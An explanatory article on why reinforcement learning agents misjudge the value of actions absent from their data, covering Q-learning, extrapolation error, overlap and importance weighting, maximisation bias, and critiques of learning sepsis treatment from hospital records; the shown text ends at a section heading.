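# How learned agents form unreliable beliefs about actions they never take

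## How an agent comes to value an action it has never tried

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards which actions to take. The agent observes a situation, acts, receives a reward (a number that scores the result), and adjusts its later choices. Its data cover only the actions that were taken, but to choose well it also needs to estimate the value of the others.

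In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) trained agents on the intensive care records of 19,275 patients with sepsis, in which an infection leads to organ failure. Every four hours the agent had to pick a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Each came in five levels, from nothing up to the highest quarter of the doses that doctors prescribed, which makes 25 combinations. The learned rules tended to recommend minimal treatment for the very sickest patients, which makes little clinical sense. Doctors treat most such patients aggressively and many of them die anyway, so the records contained many bad outcomes after aggressive treatment but almost nothing on equally sick patients who went untreated. The agent ranked the nearly untried option above the ones with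 many recorded deaths. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes sepsis as a recurring test problem in which the records still capture only part of why the sickest patients receive different treatments.

The general question is how an agent estimates the value of an action missing from its data, how wrong that estimate can be, and what, if anything, corrects it. A practical question is whether it is safer to make the agent try such actions or to prevent it from taking them.

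### States, rewards and Q-values

A state, s, is the description of the situation that the agent receives before choosing an action. In the sepsis work, the state summarised a patient's measurements. An action, a, is an option available in that state, here one of 25 treatment combinations. The reward, r, is the number the agent receives after acting. In the sepsis work, it was zero at every step except the last, when it was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died. The designers choose the reward, which is the agent's only standard of success.

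After each action, the environment moves to a next state, s′. The standard model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state s and the action a. The state must therefore contain everything relevant about the past, which is a strong assumption when the state describes a hospital patient.

A policy, π, is a rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. A doctor's prescribing habits form a policy in this sense, and so does the instruction to withhold all treatment. The return is the sum of rewards from some moment onwards:

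G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. According to Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it keeps the sum of rewards finite when the task never ends and favours reaching a goal sooner. Gottesman and colleagues used a γ of 0.95, and their patients' records averaged 13 steps. At that γ, a survival reward of 100 that is 13 steps ahead is worth about 51 now. With γ at zero, the agent would consider only the next reward, which for a sepsis patient is nearly always zero.

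The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the total future reward, discounted as above, that an agent should expect after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. It is roughly the average return over many futures that all begin with that action in that state.

This definition covers every action, including those that nobody has taken. For example, physiology and later treatment determine the true Q-value of withholding treatment from a very sick patient, even if nobody ever withholds it. The agent has an estimate of the true value, and in what follows, its "belief" about an action means only that estimate.

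An action is untried in a given state if the data never, or almost never, contain it in that state. The same action can therefore be common in one state and untried in another. For example, plenty of mildly ill patients may go without vasopressors, while almost no severely ill ones do. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (2024) uses a stricter definition, counting only actions to which the policy that generated the data gave zero probability in that state.

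### The Q-learning update

Q-learning is a widely used algorithm for estimating the Q-values of the best possible policy. It works through experience in small pieces, each consisting of a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. For each piece it makes one change:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is over all actions a′ available in the next state. The quantity r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is the target. Its first term, r, is the observed reward. Its second term estimates the discounted future reward from the highest current estimate in the next state, on the assumption that the agent will pick the action with the highest estimate from there on. If the episode ends at s′, the second term is zero. The expression in square brackets is the difference between the target and the current estimate, and the learning rate η sets how much of that difference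 to add to the estimate. Updating an estimate towards a target that contains other estimates is called bootstrapping.

For untried actions the important feature is an asymmetry in this formula. Each update changes the estimate of a single action, one that appears in the data. The maximum, however, takes in every action in the next state, including any that the data never show there. So the estimate for an untried action can influence the others without ever receiving a correction of its own. (Taking the highest of several uncertain estimates also tends to select one that is too high, an effect called overestimation.)

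A toy example from Murphy shows how value spreads backwards from a reward, one step at a time. Three squares stand in a column with an exit at each end. Leaving by the bottom exit gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 1, and every estimate starts at 0. The first episode ends with a step down from the lowest square, and the estimate for that move becomes 1. In the second episode, the estimate for moving down from the middle square rises to 0.9, because that move leads to a square where the best estimate is now 1. In the third episode, the estimate for moving down from the top square reaches 0.81.

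During the first four episodes the agent never moves up from the top square, so its estimate for that move stays at the starting value of 0. This happens to be correct, because the top exit gives no reward. If the programmer had started that one estimate at 5, a step up from the middle square would produce a target of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, when the correct value is about 0.73. The agent's estimate for the step up from the middle square would then be badly wrong even though the agent had tried that step, because the target depends on the estimate for a move it had never tried.

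### Tables and neural networks

The toy example stores its estimates in a table, with a separate entry for each pair of state and action. One entry affects another only through the update, so an action with no record keeps its starting value. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) shows that Q-learning on a fixed set of records arrives at the right values for a slightly different world. In that world, next states follow each action as often as they do in the records, and every missing action ends the episode immediately with a reward equal to its starting value.

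For part of their work, Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 750 clusters and treated each cluster as a state. With 25 treatments, that makes 18,750 entries. About 250,000 four-hour steps would supply about 13 records per entry if doctors spread their choices evenly, but they don't. Suppose 70 of every 100 patients in one cluster die under every treatment that doctors have used. Leaving discounting aside, the average final reward is −40. If the entry for no treatment started at 0 and no record ever updated it, giving no treatment looks like the best option. On this scale, a value of 0 amounts to a prediction that half the patients survive, but here it comes only from starting the table at zero.

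Tables become impractical when states are camera images or long lists of measurements, since the agent will hardly ever meet exactly the same state twice. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, a function with many adjustable weights that takes in a state and puts out an estimate for each action. Training adjusts the weights so as to shrink the squared gap between estimate and target, averaged over the recorded steps:

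( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )²

All the estimates depend on the same weights, so fitting the recorded actions also changes the estimates for unrecorded ones. This generalisation is the reason for using a network. For example, a network given outcomes at a low dose and a high dose can produce a sensible estimate for a dose in between.

The same process is much less dependable outside the range of the data. Suppose that among very sick patients 40% survive at dose level 2, 30% at level 3 and 20% at level 4, because doctors give larger doses to those in the worst condition. A straight line through these points predicts 60% survival at level 0. The line fits these rates exactly, but it could be disastrously wrong about what happens when treatment stops. A neural network can fit a curve instead, so its prediction for level 0 might be higher or lower than 60%, depending on details of the architecture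 and training that nobody chose with such patients in mind.

Fujimoto and colleagues call the resulting mistake extrapolation error, meaning the error in a Q-value that arises because the data contain little or nothing about that state and action. They note that without enough similar data, the estimate may be arbitrarily bad. A designer who stores Q-values in a table picks the value of an untried action and can look it up or set it low on purpose, but no one picks that value in an ordinary network.

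### Where the data come from

The behaviour policy is the policy that produced the data. In on-policy learning, it is also the policy the agent is evaluating and improving. The textbook example is SARSA, which uses the same update as Q-learning except that the target contains the estimate for the action the agent will actually take next instead of the maximum. Off-policy learning allows the two policies to differ. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn from an older version of the agent, from a person or from the logs of an unrelated system.

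An online agent learns while acting, so its own choices produce its data. An offline agent learns from a fixed set of records and cannot try an action to see what happens; older work calls this batch reinforcement learning. Most off-policy algorithms are not offline, because they still collect new data as they learn, as *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) explains. Q-learning, for example, can be made offline by filling its memory with existing records and setting the number of new steps to zero.

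The sepsis agent learned offline, and its behaviour policy was the combined habits of the doctors in the records. Levine and colleagues describe offline learning as answering "what if" questions. To improve on the doctors, the new policy must sometimes act differently from them, and the more it differs, the less evidence the records provide about how well it would do. A policy that copied the doctors exactly would avoid this problem but do no better than they did. How much the records can support depends on overlap, the condition that the behaviour policy had a non-zero chance of taking every action the new policy might take.

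An online agent, unlike an offline one, can test an estimate by taking the action. But a greedy agent always picks the action with the highest estimate, so it may never try an action with a low one. The usual remedy is epsilon-greedy choice, in which the agent picks an action at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest estimate. At each step, every action then has a chance of at least ε divided by the number of actions, however low its estimate. With 25 treatments and an ε of 0.1, that minimum is 0.4%.

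Epsilon-greedy is the simplest kind of forced exploration, which is any rule that makes the agent take actions it doesn't rate best, however low it rates them. In a video game, the agent loses a few rounds as a result. In the sepsis problem, with 13 decisions for an average patient, an ε of 0.1 would give about three in four patients at least one randomly chosen treatment. No hospital would allow that, which is one reason medical work of this kind relies on records.

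### Accuracy, choice and harm

An agent with a false belief about an action is not necessarily dangerous. Whether it is depends on three separate questions, which can have different answers in the same case.

The accuracy of an estimate depends on how far it is from the true Q-value, but whether a greedy agent takes the action depends only on how its estimates rank. Suppose the true value of withholding treatment is −60, the agent estimates it at −90, and the highest estimate among the other actions is −20. The estimate is wrong by 30 points, but the agent makes the same choice it would have made with the correct value. If the estimate were −10, it would be wrong by 50 points in the other direction, and the agent would withhold treatment. When forced exploration selects an action at random, the estimates don't affect the choice.

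Whether acting on the estimate does harm depends on where the agent acts. An agent that tries an overrated action in a simulation loses some points and lowers its estimate, but a patient given an overrated treatment may die before any estimate changes. Even an accurate Q-value doesn't guarantee safety, because it reflects only the outcomes included in the reward. Gottesman and colleagues mention that too much fluid can build up in the tissues and later damage organs, yet their reward depends only on whether the patient survives. An agent could therefore estimate the Q-value of a large dose of fluid correctly and still leave survivors with organ damage. An inaccurate estimate can also prevent harm, since an agent that wrongly puts a very low value on a dangerous action will avoid that action until something corrects the estimate.

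## What records of past choices can and cannot show about the alternatives

The sepsis agent overrated a treatment that rarely appeared in its records, and a different algorithm might have underrated it. Records alone provide no information about the value of an action that nobody took, so any algorithm's estimate of that value depends on an assumption from outside the records.

### Why overlap is necessary

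In the simplest case, each record contains one state s, one action a and one reward r, and the action has no later consequences. Researchers call this a contextual bandit. Write b(a | s) for the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in state s, and π(a | s) for the same probability under the new policy. In this notation, overlap means that for every action and every state that occurs,

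π(a | s) > 0 implies b(a | s) > 0.

Whether there is overlap depends on the new policy as well as on the records. If doctors vary the dose of a drug but always give some, their records have overlap for a policy that prefers the lower of those doses, but not for one that withholds the drug. Real systems often lack overlap by design. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) gives the examples of clinical guidelines that rule out a treatment for certain patients and advertising systems that never show some adverts outside set criteria.

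An example with two hypothetical worlds shows why every method needs overlap. In both, doctors give vasopressors to every patient in a certain severe state, and 40% of these patients survive. Without the drug, 10% would survive in world A and 60% in world B. Since no doctor withholds the drug, these last two survival rates don't affect the records, and every possible set of records is as probable in world A as in world B.

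An estimator is a rule that turns records into a number, so its output has the same distribution in both worlds too. Suppose it outputs x% as the survival rate without the drug. Its error is |x − 10| in world A and |x − 60| in world B, and these always add up to at least 50. The average error is therefore at least 25 points in at least one of the worlds. More records would not help, because they would all describe treated patients. If the new policy withholds the drug from only a fraction p of these patients, then by the same argument the average error in its estimated overall survival rate is at least 25p points in at least one of the worlds.

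A doctor might dismiss world B because of what is known about blood pressure. That may be reasonable, but the knowledge comes from physiology, not the records.

### Reweighting the records

When overlap does hold, importance weighting can estimate the new policy's value from the old records. It counts a record more heavily if the new policy would take the recorded action more often than the behaviour policy did:

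V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ [ π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / b(aᵢ | sᵢ) ] rᵢ

If doctors gave a certain dose to 10% of the patients in a given state and the new policy would give it to 30%, each record of a patient in that state who received the dose counts three times.

The bias from missing overlap follows in a few steps. Let q(s, a) be the mean reward of action a in state s. Among records from that state, a fraction b(a | s) contain action a, and their average contribution is q(s, a) × π(a | s) / b(a | s). Multiplying the two cancels b and leaves π(a | s) q(s, a), which is exactly what the action adds to the new policy's value. But if b(a | s) is zero, no record contains the action and its part of the sum is missing. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, state the result as

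bias = − E[ Σ π(a | s) q(s, a) ],

where the sum covers the actions with b(a | s) = 0 and E averages over states.

In effect, the estimator gives every untried action a reward of zero. An untried treatment therefore counts as certain death if survival scores 1 and death scores 0, but as certain survival if survival scores 0 and death scores −1. In one experiment, Sachdeva and colleagues shifted all the rewards from the range 0 to 1 down to the range −1 to 0. The best actions stayed the same, but the policies learned by importance weighting became much worse.

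They also work out how large a learner's error can be. Suppose that rewards lie between −1 and 0, a good policy is worth −0.1 and a bad one is worth −0.7. The bad policy puts 60% of its probability on untried actions, all with a true reward of −1. Importance weighting leaves out their contribution of −0.6 and so estimates the bad policy's value at −0.1, the same as the good one's. A learner that picks the policy with the highest estimate may therefore pick the bad one, even with unlimited data.

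In a sequence of decisions, a record's weight is the product of the ratios at every step. If a rule always picks one particular treatment in each state, a patient's record counts only if the doctors' choices matched the rule's at every step. If they agreed with the rule on 70% of decisions, independently, only about one in 100 patients with 13 decisions would match throughout. Very few records can therefore contribute to the estimate even when overlap holds. The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size. Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* as the number of independent samples from the new policy that would be as informative as the weighted records. They also note that overlap requires some randomness in how a system collects its data.

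### What outcome models add

Another approach is to fit a model q̂(s, a) of the mean reward and average its predictions over the actions the new policy would take. This direct method produces a number for any action, tried or untried, so its output doesn't show where records are missing. The model's predictions for untried actions are not checked during fitting, because the records contain no outcomes for those actions.

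The doubly robust estimator starts from the model's predictions and uses the weighted records to correct them:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ { Σₐ π(a | sᵢ) q̂(sᵢ, a) + [ π(aᵢ | sᵢ) / b(aᵢ | sᵢ) ] ( rᵢ − q̂(sᵢ, aᵢ) ) }

The estimate is called doubly robust because, when overlap holds, it is right on average if either the model q̂ or the probabilities b are right. The correction compares predictions with actual rewards, which is possible only for actions in the records. For those actions, it cancels the model's average error. An untried action has no recorded reward to compare, so it contributes only π(a | s) q̂(s, a), the model's own prediction. Tamano notes that the bias then depends on the model's error for exactly these untried actions. If a model predicts 50% survival without vasopressors, a doubly robust estimate will use that 50% in both world A and world B.

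Sachdeva and colleagues tested the effect of a weaker reward model by training it on fewer and fewer of the available input features. The direct method and the doubly robust estimator had both done well with a good model, but neither has any safeguard against a poor one, and the policies learned with them became substantially less accurate as the model got cruder.

### Missing overlap and hidden confounding

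Records can also mislead about actions that doctors take all the time. Ge, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Causal Decision Making*, define a confounder as a common cause of the action and the reward. Suppose that half of the patients in one recorded state are frail in a way that doctors can see at the bedside but the records omit. The following invented figures show what can happen:

| Patients | Given the drug | Survive with it | Survive without it |
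|---|---|---|---|
| Frail | 90% | 40% | 30% |
| Robust | 10% | 90% | 80% |
| All, as recorded | 50% | 45% | 75% |

The drug raises survival by 10 points in both groups, but in the combined records it appears to lower survival by 30 points. Overlap is excellent, since doctors treat half of the patients. More records of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

An analyst can look for missing overlap by counting how often each action occurs in each state. These counts do not reveal hidden confounding, and Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistic can verify that the records contain every confounder. Someone who knows the disease has to judge whether they do.

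Attempts to fix one problem can worsen the other. Recording frailty would remove the confounding in the table, but each added variable splits the patients into smaller groups, and some groups may contain nobody who went untreated. If doctors gave the drug to every frail patient, recording frailty would reveal that the data contain no evidence on frail patients without the drug. Using a coarser state keeps the groups large but risks merging patients whom doctors had good reason to treat differently. The results can also depend heavily on which patients are merged. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted their sepsis patients into 100 clusters and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the recommended treatment matched that of the original run only 26% of the time.

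### What an analyst can do without overlap

Trimming leaves out the states in which overlap fails and evaluates the policy on the rest. The estimate may be sound, but it does not apply to the patients left out, who in the sepsis records would include many of the sickest. A variant keeps every state but deletes the untried actions from the new policy and rescales the remaining probabilities. This removes the bias but rules out an untried action even when it is the best one. The variant performed poorly in experiments by Sachdeva and colleagues, who suspect that it often deleted the best action.

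Researchers can also change the policy under study. *Positivity-free Policy Learning with Observational Data* (Zhao, Chambaz and colleagues, 2023) considers a choice between treating and not treating, and multiplies the existing odds of treatment by a factor δ. If doctors treat 20% of the patients in some state, the odds are 1 to 4. Doubling them gives 2 to 4, so the new policy treats a third. Where doctors treat nobody, the odds are zero and stay at zero whatever δ is. The policy therefore never requires an outcome that the records lack, and the method needs no overlap assumption, though it still needs the records to contain all the confounders. The method does not answer the original question if that question was about treating everyone.

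Sachdeva and colleagues let a policy use untried actions but cap the total probability it puts on them. They enforce the cap using the fact that the importance weights average one minus that probability, so an average weight of 0.8 in a large sample indicates that the new policy puts about 20% of its probability on untried actions. This approach was among the best in their tests and needed no reward model. Pessimistic training methods serve a similar purpose by lowering the estimated values of poorly supported actions.

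Smoothness assumptions let the analyst keep the original question. In the earlier example, 40% of very sick patients survive at dose level 2, the lowest level with any records. If there is no confounding and survival can change by at most 10 percentage points from one level to the next, survival at level 0 must lie between 20% and 60%. The straight line through the data predicted 60%, the most optimistic value in that range. If the limit is 20 points per level, the range widens to between 0% and 80%. Zhao and colleagues cite work by Khan and others that derives ranges from this type of assumption. The limit is hard to choose because nobody can check that it holds at level 0 without records there.

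Tamano's method bases its weights on how common an action was given the person's earlier state. Overlap may hold in that state even if it fails in the current one. The estimate is unbiased assuming instead that, for a given action and earlier state, the reward model's error does not vary with the current state. Again, the records cannot test that assumption for untried actions.

Bounds require only the lowest and highest possible reward. On the sepsis scale, these are −100 and +100. Suppose that a new policy puts 80% of its probability on treatments in the records, with a mean reward of 30, and 20% on untried ones. The recorded treatments contribute 0.8 × 30 = 24. The untried ones contribute something between 0.2 × (−100) = −20 and 0.2 × 100 = +20, so the policy's value is between 4 and 44. In general,

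width of the range = (highest reward − lowest reward) × probability on untried actions.

Here that is 200 × 0.2 = 40. More records would make the estimate of 24 more precise but would not narrow this range. If the doctors' own policy is worth 25, the data do not show whether the new policy is better or worse.

Over many decisions the range can become too wide to be of use. A policy with a 5% chance of choosing an untried treatment at each of 13 decisions has about a 49% chance of choosing at least one. If nothing is known about how such patients fare, the range for the policy's value is about 97 points wide on a 200-point scale. (This ignores discounting.)

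### When data cover every feature but still fall short

The usual way to try to get more out of limited data is to generalise from recorded actions to similar ones. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) shows that this can fail even under favourable conditions. The paper describes each pair of state and action by d numbers, called features, and assumes that for every policy the true Q-values are exactly a weighted sum of these features. It also assumes that the data cover all d features as evenly as possible. For a single decision, ordinary linear regression would then need only a modest number of records, even to predict rewards for pairs outside the data. For H decisions in a row, estimating a policy's value to within a constant error with 90% probability can require a number of records that grows as (d/2)^H,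 whatever the method.

The proof uses a problem with k = d/2 ordinary states and one special state at each step. The data include both available actions in every ordinary state, but never the special state. The special state's features are the sum of the ordinary states' features for one of the actions, divided by √k. Because Q-values are weighted sums of features, the special state's value must be √k times the value of that action in an ordinary state. That action also leads from each ordinary state to the special state of the next step, so the values grow by a factor of √k with each step back from the end.

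At the last step, each ordinary state gives a reward of either +1 or −1. The policy's value from the special starting state is 0 if these rewards average exactly zero, and 1 if they average k^(−H/2). To distinguish the two cases, a method has to detect that tiny average. With 20 features and H = 10 steps, k is 10 and the average is 0.00001, which takes on the order of ten billion final-step records to detect.

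Enough data would settle the question here, whereas no amount could separate world A from world B. The theorem concerns a worst case, so it does not show that practical problems are usually this hard. No agent could have produced these data by acting in the problem, because one of the recorded actions leads straight to the special state, which would then appear in the records too. Wang and colleagues prove another exponential bound for data that a fixed policy did produce, though under a weaker assumption about the features.

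They also identify two conditions, either of which is enough to avoid the exponential growth. The first is that the data is close to what the new policy would encounter. The second is policy completeness, which means that whenever the value estimates at one step are a weighted sum of the features, the targets built from them for the step before are too. An agent can also avoid the problem by collecting new runs of its own, which an offline agent cannot do.

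### Records of sepsis treatment

The best-known attempt to learn treatment from hospital records is the AI Clinician. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) trained it on admissions to a Boston hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. It chose among the same 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor as the agent described earlier. Importance weighting gave its policy an estimated value of 84.5 on the scale from −100 to +100, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians' policy.

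To guard against missing overlap, Komorowski and colleagues let the system choose only treatments that doctors had often given in the same state, and excluded transitions that occurred fewer than five times. Each single recommendation therefore had some support. But in the test hospitals, the vasopressor dose was very close to the recommended one 58% of the time, and the fluid dose about 36% of the time. Both doses can have matched at most about 36% of the time, so doctors' choices probably rarely matched the AI's policy throughout a long stay.

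To avoid discarding every patient whose treatment ever differed from the AI's recommendation, the researchers evaluated a softened policy that follows the recommendation 99% of the time and uses the other 24 treatments for the remaining 1%. This includes all patients in the calculation but hardly changes which ones affect the result. If the 1% is split evenly, and doctors chose the recommended treatment and one of the others equally often, a record of the other treatment gets about 1/2,400 as much weight at that step as a record of the recommended one.

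Gottesman and colleagues counted how many patients contributed to an estimate of this type. They studied a separate model trained on the same Boston database, and their paper appeared a few months before the AI Clinician. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal co-wrote both papers. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients had a non-zero weight under the learned policy. These patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for all patients. Even a rule that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched the treatment of only 167 patients throughout their stays.

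With so few patients, one estimator ranked a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors above all the others. For that policy, it counted only patients who had received neither, and they were at low risk to begin with. An estimate from a fitted model of the patients varied much less but was far too optimistic. It put the value of the learned policy at about 70, when for stays of average length a value of about 50 would already have meant that nobody died.

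Komorowski and colleagues also supported their AI's recommendations with the finding that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched them. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for their own learned policy, but also for a policy that picked treatments at random and for one that never treated anybody. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often. Most of the recommended doses in that study were small compared with the largest ones doctors gave, so the patients whose doses were furthest from the recommendation tended to be the sickest, whichever policy made it. Lower mortality among patients whose doses matched the AI's advice is therefore weak evidence that the advice is good.

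In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a policy of giving no drugs scored higher than the clinicians in most of the AI Clinician paper's 500 repeated runs. They rebuilt the system using 5,366 patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. In a chart of one patient's treatment, the rebuilt agent recommended nothing for hours while blood pressure was below the usual target. They attribute this to the evaluation method, which gives almost no weight to patients whom the AI would have treated very differently. Deaths among the hardest cases therefore lower the clinicians' score but barely affect the score of an AI that would have treated those patients differently.

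The chart is weaker evidence than the argument about weights. The rebuilt system used sicker patients, one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones, and new code. In the test hospitals, the original AI Clinician recommended vasopressors 30% of the time and doctors gave them 17% of the time, so the original system did not generally favour withholding them. The objection to the evaluation applies even if the original would not have made the same mistake with that patient.

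More recent work still estimates policy values from records, but can add other evidence. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compares the estimated value of AI-recommended treatments with that of the treatments clinicians originally prescribed. It also uses experts' scores for a grid of possible doses to assess critical care physicians' decisions. Experts can score a combination that no doctor gave, for which the records contain no outcome. But the scores depend on the experts' judgement, which comes from much the same practice as the records.

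### Records of fixed rankings

Online platforms have far more records than hospitals, but often much less variety in them. Many platforms always show a user the ranking that their software scores highest. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies Under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three items, which can appear in six orders. The old system always shows the same order. The new policy would show that order 10% of the time and the other five, which the user has never seen, the remaining 90%. Importance weighting multiplies the recorded rewards by 0.1 and adds nothing for the other five orders. Treating each position separately helps only a little, because the log still lacks six of the nine combinations of item and position.

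The method uses the randomness in what users click. Even if the ranking never changes, a user may click the first item on one visit and the third on another. The method compares how often users would click each item under the two policies, rather than how often each policy shows a given ranking. In the example, users click one item 20% of the time under the old ranking and would click it 48% of the time under the new policy, so any reward that follows a click on it is multiplied by 2.4. The estimate is unbiased if every item that might get a click under the new policy could also have got one under the old, and if the reward after a click depends on the item and not on its neighbours.

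The two-world argument still applies to the click probabilities. Calculating the 48% requires knowing how often this user would click the item in orders the user has never seen. Tanaka and colleagues estimate this with a neural network trained on the log, and the network has to generalise from users who saw other rankings. They show that the remaining bias depends on errors in the ratios of click probabilities. The method therefore replaces an assumption about rewards with one about clicks, which may well be easier to get right because platforms record so many clicks.

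In simulations with six items and six positions, the new method had much lower error than the older estimators at every log size from 500 to 4,000 records. Its error was also close to that of a version that used the true click probabilities. Every simulated user saw every item, which favours a method based on clicks. A harder test used rewards from logged interactions between users and videos on the Chinese app Kuaishou, with simulated clicks. It had ten videos for six positions, and neither the old nor the new policy was random. The new policy would have shown some users a video that the old policy never showed them, so they had no chance to click it. The method still had lower error than its competitors, but a noticeable bias remained.

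## Why wrong values for untried actions persist, and in which direction

An agent that learns by acting tests its estimates only for the actions it takes. If it overrates an action, it takes that action, gets less reward than expected and lowers the estimate, but if it underrates an action, it does something else and the estimate stays too low. The errors that last are therefore mostly underestimates. An agent that learns from fixed records cannot test any of its estimates, so its overestimates last as well. It still picks the action with the highest estimate, which tends to be one it overrates, so the errors that affect its behaviour are mostly overestimates.

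### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Suppose a state has ten untried actions, each with a true value of 0, and the agent's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten is 1.54 on average and falls below zero only about once in a thousand cases. The average highest estimate is 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with a hundred. This effect is usually called maximisation bias.

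Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, traced failures of Q-learning to it. They assumed errors spread evenly between −ε and ε. If all n actions in the next state have the same true value, the target in the Q-learning update is then too high by an average of

γ ε (n − 1) / (n + 1).

This is the worst case. If one action is better than the rest by more than 2ε, the agent picks it whatever the errors are, and the bias is zero. Thrun and Schwartz expected navigation tasks to come close to the worst case, because many movements lead to equally good places. They expected the bias to be closer to zero in games, because a position usually offers few good moves.

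*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) considers m actions with equal true values and estimates whose errors add up to zero. If the average squared error is C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For ten actions and C = 1, this bound is 1/3. The result holds for errors from any source, random or not.

They also gave a demonstration without noise. For each of ten actions, they fitted a curve to the exact true values at a set of states, leaving out two neighbouring states that differed from action to action. The ten actions had identical true values, yet the highest of the ten curves lay above the truth almost everywhere. A more flexible curve passed through every point it was fitted to but was further off in the gaps between them. An untried action leaves a similar gap in the data, often a much wider one.

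One remedy is to keep two sets of value estimates, using one to choose the action and the other to estimate its value. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) introduced this method. In the example with ten actions, it removes the bias completely if the errors in the two sets are independent. But two networks trained on the same records may well make the same mistake about an untried action, in which case the second estimate won't correct the first.

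### How bootstrapping makes the error grow

Q-learning puts the highest estimate for the next state into its target, so the bias moves back to the action before it and from there to earlier ones. Suppose that every reward is 0, that γ is 0.99 and that each state offers ten actions like those above. If the estimates in the next state are already too high by B, taking their maximum adds another 1.54, and the estimate for the action that led there becomes too high by

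0.99 × (B + 1.54).

If B starts at 0, it is 1.52 after the first round of updates and 3.03 after the second. The excess reaches about 15 after ten rounds and about 97 after a hundred, and it levels off at 0.99 × 1.54 / (1 − 0.99), or about 152. The agent then estimates its return at about 152, even though every reward is zero.

The calculation assumes that each round brings new errors of the same size, and that the estimates for untried actions rise along with those for recorded ones. The second assumption is false for a table but plausible for a neural network, because its estimates share weights. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021) describe the resulting loop in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*. A high estimate for an untried action raises the estimate for the recorded action before it. Because the network's output varies smoothly, this can raise the estimate for the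 untried action too, and the loop repeats. They prove that training can then diverge, with estimates growing without limit, so estimates in real networks could exceed 152. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) still starts from the same problem, a build-up of errors that no new data can correct.

If every estimate were too high by 152, the agent would still make the right choices, because only the ranking matters. But van Hasselt and colleagues point out that in practice the excess differs between states and actions. Suppose an agent can move to a state with one well-documented action worth 1, or to a state with ten untried actions, each worth 0. It values the second state at 1.54 on average, so it will usually go there. In general, maximisation bias makes states look better the less data the agent has about them.

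Thrun and Schwartz worked out when this bias would make learning fail. In their setting the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, so estimates should rise as the agent gets closer. If every target has the maximum bias, the last step before the goal has a value of 1 and the step before it has a value of γ(1 + c), where c is ε(n − 1)/(n + 1). The earlier step looks better than reaching the goal if γ exceeds 1/(1 + c), which is about 0.97 with five actions and errors of up to 0.05. They also calculated that on a path of 60 steps, Q-learning should fail if the errors exceed about 0.009, even if the agent has learned all the later steps correctly.

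A simulated robot with five actions failed to learn at all when the discount factor γ was 0.98 or higher. With one type of network, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although no return could exceed 1.

### What Q-learning solves when the records are fixed

When Q-learning stores its values in a table, the theorem by Fujimoto and colleagues described earlier shows that it finds the optimal values of a modified problem. In that problem, transitions follow the frequencies in the recorded data, and taking an action missing from the data ends the episode with that action's starting value as the reward.

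Repeatedly drawing records at random produces the same data as trying every recorded action infinitely often in the substitute problem, so the standard proof that Q-learning converges applies there, provided the learning rate shrinks in a suitable way. An entry without records never changes, as the substitute problem requires.

Further training therefore cannot remove the error. It brings the agent closer to the best policy for the wrong problem, and under that policy the agent may take many steps to reach an untried action with a high starting value.

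In a table, whether the estimates for untried actions are too high or too low depends on how the starting values compare with the rewards. If all rewards are zero, no estimate in the table can exceed the highest starting value, whereas a network's estimates can.

A method that generalises between states can learn wrong values even from records of perfect behaviour. Fujimoto and colleagues show this with two states and two actions, x and y. Taking x in the first state gives a reward of 1, and nothing else gives any reward. The best policy alternates between the states, taking x in the first and y in the second, and the records contain one example of each. Their example method estimates an action's value from records of the same action in similar states. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, it correctly values x in the first state at 50.3 and y in the second at 49.7. But because there is only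 one record of x, it also values x at 50.3 in the second state. The agent therefore keeps choosing x there and gets no reward. A single attempt during training would have shown that x gives no reward in that state, but an agent that learns only from fixed records cannot make one.

### What acting corrects

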